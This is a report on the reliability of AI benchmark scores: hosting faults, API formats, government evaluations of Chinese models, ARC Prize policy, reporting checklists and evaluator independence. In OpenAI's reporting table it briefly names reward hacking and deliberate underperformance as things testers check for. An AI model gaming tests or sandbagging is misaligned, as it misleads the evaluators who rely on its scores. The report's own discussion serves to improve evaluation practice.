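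Epoch AI did not observe reduced precision (quantisation) among the faults it found, but it could easily have missed it. To detect quantisation from outside, a tester needs a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the host's software and control over the random numbers used to generate text. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary serving faults can greatly lower scores, but not how reduced precision affects them.

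Epoch AI also found that hosts served newer models worse, based on a comparison of GLM-4.6 with established models such as Qwen3. Bugs that often accompany a release and disappear later could explain this. But GLM-4.6 can reason at length before it answers, which this version of Qwen3 does not do, so output limits and timeouts may hurt GLM-4.6 more regardless of its age. If the finding is right, scores for open-weight models are least reliable in the first days after release, when most people look at them.

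OpenRouter paid for the credits used on its platform, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. Epoch AI reported faults on OpenRouter's own connections, so there is little sign of favouritism. The models date from 2025 and hosts may have fixed these faults since, so the experiment is a poor guide to which host is best today.

### The format of a request

Testers often send requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format because nearly every other developer and host accepts it, so one program can test many models. But some features work only in a developer's own format. Anthropic, for example, supports only some of its features through Chat Completions.

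The choice of interface can affect scores for both closed and open-weight models. OpenAI gained up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified by using its newer Responses interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer over many messages. A likely cause is that the model loses its earlier reasoning between messages, as OpenAI's models did on ARC-AGI-3. Moonshot AI's API now checks that users send this reasoning back correctly.

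Both figures come from companies that recommend their own interface, and both benchmarks involve many steps. On a test like GPQA Diamond, where the model answers each question once, there is no earlier reasoning to lose, so the format should matter less.

Epoch AI's methods page still listed Chat Completions as the format for OpenAI's models in late November 2026. The same page describes a version of FrontierMath from February 2025, so the listed format may also be out of date. If it is current, Epoch AI may be underestimating OpenAI's models by a few points on long tasks.

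### Moonshot AI's checks on hosts

A developer's own API is the obvious reference for judging other hosts. Moonshot AI uses its API this way in a public test, the K2 Vendor Verifier. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a host a fixed set of conversations and compares the replies with those from Moonshot AI's API. It checks whether the model calls a tool in the same places and whether each call has the required format.

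In results from November 15, 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* counted 1,958 tool calls by K2 Thinking through the standard API and 1,984 through the company's Turbo service, a difference of 1%. At Fireworks, the model made 1,703 calls, 13% fewer than through the standard API. Every call at all three was valid, so a check of the format alone would have missed this difference. Fewer calls could lower an agent's score if the agent guesses instead of looking something up, but the test does not measure this.

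Moonshot AI competes with these hosts for customers, and it treats its own output as correct by definition. But the code for the check is public, and EvalScope, a separate testing tool, includes a version of it, so a host can repeat the comparison. The check covers only tool calls, so a host could pass it and still cut off a long answer to a science question. For other benchmarks, Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* refers testers to a guide with recommended settings.

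### CAISI's own servers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), avoids outside hosts by running Chinese models itself. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI ran the downloaded parameters locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

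In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the output limit, maximum reasoning and the retention of earlier reasoning. It checked for serving faults by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes a similar set-up. CAISI ran an 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers, and reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one mathematics benchmark, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 97.1%, but would have appeared several points worse without the prompt.

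These precautions rule out the gross failures that Epoch AI found at some hosts. They are less useful for detecting problems in agent tasks, because a model can answer single questions normally while its tool calls fail. This matters for the DeepSeek evaluation, where several of the largest gaps came from agent tasks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
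| FrontierScience, science questions | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench, unpublished coding tasks | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 Semi-Private, puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI combined its benchmark results using a formula much like Arena's, in which the chance of success depends on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results put it close to models that were two months old.

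The choice of benchmarks explains much of this disagreement. V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but is far behind on the unpublished coding tasks and puzzles. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is good protection against picking ones where DeepSeek did badly. Lower scores on unpublished tasks could mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests. A fault in tool use could also explain the coding gap, but not the 17-point deficit on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which do not require tools.

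### Where CAISI's comparisons are open to criticism

To test ability in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used versions of the American models without the filters that block dangerous requests. This suits a comparison of ability, since refusals would have lowered the American scores. But the public cannot use these versions, while anyone can download GLM-5.2, which never refused in ten tests of writing software exploits. The gap in hacking ability between the models is therefore larger than the gap in what the public can get from them.

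CAISI's cost comparison has a different problem, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers but calculated the cost from DeepSeek's list prices. It found the model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. But a customer who avoids DeepSeek's API has to pay another host's price and may get worse answers.

Readers could check less of the July 2026 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. CAISI ran it with the UK's AI Security Institute before the parameters were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the two bodies ran only selected tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but does not describe that setup. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits. The comparison figure of 76.2% was an average of unnamed American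 models, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Readers therefore cannot tell which models produced that average or whether they were on sale to the public. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the best model in the GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier, had scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, so the unnamed group must include a model that scored higher. GLM-5.2's score also rose from 21.4% to 24% between the two reports, without explanation.

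Still, the main conclusion about Kimi K3 is probably right. On 41 exploit tasks, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20. Bad hosting is unlikely to explain this, because Kimi K3 worked well enough to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Epoch AI also found that a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, trails the best closed models. It scored as well as the best of them had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

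CAISI also has a stake in how these comparisons turn out. When it published the first DeepSeek evaluation, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. This is a reason for another tester to repeat the results, which is possible for the public benchmarks because the Chinese models are free to download. CAISI's reports also include findings that favour Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's lower costs.

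### Secret questions and the developer's API

The developer's API is usually the safest choice for avoiding serving faults, but Epoch AI warns that it often has weaker data security than other hosts. This hardly matters for GPQA Diamond, because its questions are already public. For unpublished tasks, a tester has to weigh the risk of a wrong score against the risk of later contamination. Anthropic's storage rule created a similar problem for Fable 5, but testers could not avoid it by using another host.

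With an open-weight model, a tester can send public questions to both the developer's API and another host. If the scores match, the tester runs the secret questions only at the other host. Epoch AI similarly tries to reproduce known scores at outside hosts, and calls the process laborious and costly. CAISI sent nothing to the APIs of DeepSeek or Z.ai, so neither company received its unpublished coding tasks. It used cloud APIs for the American models, however, so the companies running those APIs received the tasks it gave those models.

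Testers cannot use this solution on launch day if the developer releases the parameters later. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 before its parameters, according to NIST. Until the parameters appear, outsiders cannot check that the API runs the same model people will be able to download. The two can differ, as they did when Meta used a separate version of Llama 4 on Arena.

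### How large a gap hosting could explain

Serving faults usually lower a model's score, and they affect open-weight models most because so many companies run them. This includes American open-weight models such as gpt-oss. But comparisons of the best Chinese and American models are typically between an open-weight Chinese model and a closed American one that only its developer and a few partners serve, so careless testing tends to favour the American model.

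Failed requests can easily distort small gaps between models' scores. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, CAISI measured 83.8% on GPQA, against 86.9% for GPT-5. If a host had failed to answer 4% of the questions and the tester had counted them as wrong, Kimi's score would have dropped to about 80.4% and the gap would have doubled. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. If the two models were equally capable, failed requests alone could produce that gap only if Kimi had lost nearly half of its attempts, which a tester who read the logs would notice.

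## Written rules for testing and reporting

In each of these cases, a tester or a lab had to choose a host, a harness, a budget or a way to count refusals, and readers often learned of the choice only afterwards. Several organisations have now written voluntary rules for such choices. ARC Prize has a policy for its own tests, OpenAI has published advice on what outside testers should report, and a group of safety evaluators has agreed on a standard for independence.

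### ARC Prize's rules on money, people and timing

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation discloses every donor, including labs that give computing credits, and gives no sponsor privileged access to unpublished tasks. Disclosure lets readers look for favouritism, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. When ARC Prize announced its first donations from five labs, it set the money aside for ARC-AGI-3, so future contestants helped pay for the test.

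Board members and staff must declare any equity, advisory role, or past or pending job at a lab. Anyone with such an interest stays out of decisions about testing that lab or publishing its scores. For example, someone who hopes to join OpenAI cannot decide when to publish OpenAI's score. As a result, a small organisation may have to make some decisions without the people who know most about the lab.

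A panel of three professors reviews ARC Prize's policy and scoring method. ARC Prize announced that the panel would audit its verification process, but the panel now gives only a high-level review and does not check every result. It could object to a biased scoring formula, but it would probably not catch a faulty run.

The zero-data-retention rule protects the unpublished tasks, at the price of gaps in the ranking such as Fable 5's missing scores in June.

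ARC Prize publishes a score within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. This prevents labs from hiding a bad result but gives ARC Prize less time to investigate a strange one. For unreleased models, the 30 days begin only at release, and ARC Prize does not promise to publish scores for versions that are never released. A lab could therefore submit several versions and release the best, as labs did on Arena. ARC Prize limits this by refusing to serve as a development tool, so labs should not expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback. Labs lose some useful information about their models as a result, but they can still practise on the public tasks.

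### The $10 million threshold

ARC Prize's revenue threshold for commercial APIs is $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with many customers would lose business by tuning its model to one benchmark. Small companies may also be more tempted to tune their models, since some startups use ARC-AGI scores to raise money.

However, high revenue is weak evidence about any particular model. OpenAI's revenue was well above the threshold in December 2024, when it had trained o3 on 300 of ARC-AGI-1's public tasks. ARC Prize allows such training, but it is still preparation for the test, and commercial pressure did not prevent it.

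A better reason for the threshold is that each additional API is another place the unpublished tasks could leak from. Limiting the number of companies reduces that risk and keeps the workload manageable for a small nonprofit.

The threshold is hardest on small labs with closed models. They can post a score on the Community Leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not verify those scores by default. To get a score verified from there, a lab usually has to publish its full solution, which must run within 12 hours and cost at most $10,000. A lab that sells access to a closed model cannot do this without giving away its product. It therefore needs revenue to get a verified score, even though that score might have helped it win customers. Labs with open-weight models have it easier, because ARC Prize can test a selected model through another company's API.

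### One run per model

ARC Prize caps each run at $10,000, runs the test once and does not average scores. The cap protects its budget and keeps a lab from buying a high score with unlimited computing, but it can also hide abilities that appear only at higher spending. All twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 exceeded the cap, although the written policy allows no exceptions. Other labs therefore cannot tell when they would get an exception.

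A score from a single run also depends more on chance than an average of several runs. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 tasks and has an even chance of solving each of the other 40. Its expected score is 80%, but its score varies between runs with a standard error of √(40 × 0.25), or 3.2 points. If ARC Prize tested two identical copies of this model once each, their scores would differ by 5 points or more almost a third of the time. With four runs of each copy, the averages would differ that much only about 3% of the time.

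Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. ARC Prize could not afford that many runs for the most expensive models, but it could repeat the test on cheaper ones. If a model costs $500 per run, 20 runs would cost as much as one run at the $10,000 cap.

### Comparing public and unpublished tasks

To detect leaks, ARC Prize tracks the gap between models' scores on public and Semi-Private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so models should usually do better on them. If the gap narrows over time, labs may have seen some of the Semi-Private tasks.

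But the gap can also narrow without a leak. In ARC Prize's December 2024 test, o3 scored 7 points higher on the public tasks at the lower computing level and 4 points higher at the higher level. Nothing had leaked between the two results; the model had more attempts at the higher level, which moved both scores closer to 100%. A model that scores 98% on both sets has almost no gap to track.

A leak can also leave the gap between public and Semi-Private scores unchanged. If a lab trains on the public tasks and on leaked Semi-Private ones, both scores may rise by the same amount.

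The rule about a narrowing gap has the direction wrong for ARC-AGI-3, where a leak would widen the gap. ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the Semi-Private ones and expects higher Semi-Private scores, which a leak would raise further. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, so even the normal direction of the gap is uncertain.

When outsiders submit their own systems for verification, ARC Prize accepts a new score if the two results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. With limits as wide as 10 or 15 points, a submission could gain several points from leaked tasks and still pass.

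New tasks are a stronger defence, and ARC Prize releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, keeps a holdout set for its evaluations and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the other tasks. It also puts unique pieces of text, called canary strings, into its tests so that it can search for leaked copies.

### What OpenAI wants testers to report

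OpenAI's May 2026 guide ends with a list of details that reports on AI agents should include where security and confidentiality allow. Most of these details would have helped readers in one of the earlier cases.

| Item | What the report should state | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates the limit of a model's ability or tests safeguards | GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% |
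| Content | Which skills or failures the tasks test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, close to the leaders in science but far behind on unpublished coding tasks |
| Tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Fable 5's scores with answers from Opus 4.8 |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost and, where applicable, cost per success | o3's 25% on FrontierMath |
| Elicitation | How the harness was chosen to bring out the result, and how closely the test matches the claim | GPT-5.4's 51% and 95% on CORE-Bench in two harnesses |
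| Validity checks | How testers looked for reward hacking, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how this affected the score | GPT-5.4's time horizon of 13 or 6 hours |

The list omits error bars, who paid for the test, and whether the lab could edit the report. OpenAI wrote the list for outside testers, but the largest unexplained gaps, for o3 and o3-mini, came from its own announcements. Labs should report the same details when they publish their own scores.

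### Codex as a baseline

OpenAI also asks outside capability testers to run its models at least once in Codex, which it calls a "common floor", because a bare interface can make a model look weaker than it is. GPT-5.5, for example, did better in OpenAI's hacking tests when the harness used compaction. In a safety test, an underestimate could lead a lab to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

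GPT-5.4's results on CORE-Bench support this request. A tester who used only the shared harness would have missed almost half of what the model could do. But Vals AI's tests of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified showed that Codex does not always give the higher score. A Codex run is therefore a useful addition to other tests of an OpenAI model but a poor replacement for them.

OpenAI's other suggestion, using Codex CLI as the shared harness for comparing labs, is riskier. Once testers have set up Codex for OpenAI's models, the easiest option is to run every other model in it too. Competitors would then have to train their models to work well in OpenAI's software or accept lower scores. OpenAI could change that software at any time, although testers can keep using a fixed version because the code is open.

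Testers can get most of the benefit without this risk by running every lab's model in that lab's own product as a baseline, then comparing the models in a harness that no lab controls.

### AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the relationship between the tester and the lab. The forum is a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the launch event, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, the auditing institute AVERI and Transluce itself, a nonprofit research lab. SecureBio helped develop the standard, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) notes that METR staff contributed.

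SecureBio's account of how it applies AEF-1 shows what the standard covers:

- **Access.** The tester needs enough access and resources, and discloses which versions of the model it could use. If the access was too limited for a sound judgment, SecureBio says so in its public report. AEF-1's guideline of 20 business days belongs here.
- **Independence.** The lab must not control the tester's organisation or finances. SecureBio sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never payment that depends on the results.
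- **Control of the analysis.** The tester chooses the methods and writes the conclusions.
- **Disclosure.** The report describes the tests, settings, results and potential conflicts of interest. The tester may remove confidential or dangerous details, but must indicate whether this affects the conclusions. SecureBio does not let labs remove a result because it is unfavourable.

By September 2026, Transluce had applied AEF-1 in an evaluation of how models affect mental health, METR in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio in its general principles. All three had helped to launch the forum or write the standard, so their use of it is weak evidence that other organisations will adopt it.

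*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the AEF-1 checklist. The checklist covers jobs that staff hold at the lab or a direct competitor while evaluating the lab, but not jobs they recently left or hope to get. The scientific journal PNAS requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, and ARC Prize's recusal rule covers both past and pending jobs.

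In its November assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR could correctly answer "No" to the checklist question even though one team member had been in job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, but a less careful tester could complete the same checklist without telling readers about such talks. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before working on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not show this.

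AEF-1 also bars the lab under test from controlling the assessor, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that OpenAI announced as an outside assessor in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the assessment. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, the ban should also cover the tested lab's competitors, because they benefit from a bad result.

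The hardest problem is that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope that the lab will invite it back, which no disclosure form can rule out. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also asks labs to choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them. The heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis signed in a personal capacity. Under the condition on other business, Artificial Analysis might not qualify to work inside a lab that is a major customer of its private benchmarking.

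Public authorities may eventually set firmer requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice.

### Outside auditors for every model release

A more ambitious proposal would have outside auditors, not the labs, run every benchmark in a model's release announcement. Labs change their methods from one release to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic apparently tested Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning and averaged 5 runs. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it went back to 5 runs, at maximum effort. Google averaged 10 runs for Gemini 3, and OpenAI averaged 4 for o3-mini.

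Under the proposal, a lab would give the auditor access to a nearly final model at least a week before launch. The auditor would test the model in a standard set-up and, if the lab wished, again with the lab's own harness and tools. It would publish both scores on launch day, much as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. The auditors would be nonprofits with several funders, and labs would hold no seats on their boards.

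The model for this is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. They first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has often made its tests harder since then, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

The comparison with AI is limited because a benchmark may become useless if a lab trains on the answers, while a crash test still works when manufacturers know exactly what it involves. A lab can also change a model on its servers after the test, so the auditor would have to repeat some tests on the public version. Under the proposal, labs would still choose which benchmarks the auditor runs. They could leave out any test on which their model does badly, so the auditors should also require a common set of tests for every lab.

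Cost is a serious objection. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark cost about $359,000 in total at list prices. But labs already pay for computing when they run these tests themselves, and they pay less than list price. The main added expense would be the auditors' staff.

Auditors still need funding that no single lab can withdraw. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable and proposes that frontier labs pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would make it harder for one lab to punish a tester, but the labs together would still influence who gets paid unless outsiders decided how to spend the money.

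Labs may also object that auditors would learn their secrets, but this objection is weaker for benchmarks than for risk assessments. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's November report because it concerned internal research, whereas an auditor can run most benchmarks through an API. The second set-up is harder, because a lab may want to use an unreleased harness. If the auditor cannot describe that harness, readers cannot reproduce the score or judge whether the lab built the harness for the test.

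The auditor also has secrets to protect, because it would send unpublished tasks to every lab it tests. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The partners published the method but no score. In an earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit OpenMined used the old model GPT-2 and only five rows of test data. The technique could eventually protect secret benchmarks, but neither exercise shows that it works for a full test of a frontier model.

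An auditor that returns for every release may grow too close to the lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators to reduce this risk. For benchmarks, the same auditor should still test every lab in a given period, because scores from auditors using different settings would be hard to compare.

The outside scrutiny that labs have accepted so far has mainly concerned risks. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Its arrangement with METR covers risk assessments but not the scores Anthropic publishes in release announcements.

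### The highest score in Epoch AI's index

Rules also matter when someone combines test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a single scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Labs themselves reported the scores for 14 of the benchmarks, most of them older.

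If a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different levels of reasoning effort or different hosts, Epoch AI uses the highest because it wants to measure the upper end of what each model can do. This is a sensible precaution for open-weight models, since bad hosts won't lower a model's score as long as one host is good.

But the highest of several scores is partly luck, as it was for private variants on Arena. Suppose a model is equally good at every setting and its score varies by 3 points from run to run. The highest of two scores is 1.7 points too high on average, the highest of four 3.1 points, and the highest of six 3.8. A model with a single score has no such advantage. Random errors tend to cancel out across many benchmarks, but this error raises scores on average, so combining more benchmarks does not remove it. The real effect is probably smaller, because settings usually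 differ in quality and Epoch AI averages repeated runs on some of its own tests.

The rule therefore favours labs whose models have many settings and are tested most. These are mostly the large labs because, as a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models. Models with fewer than four benchmark scores do not appear in the index. The rule also favours models that do best at a very expensive setting, because the index ignores cost.

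*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an alternative to Epoch AI's index that scores a model separately at each level of reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5 has one value in Epoch AI's index but four entries in the alternative, each with its own estimate and range of uncertainty. With separate entries, a reader can compare two labs' models at the settings a customer would pay for.
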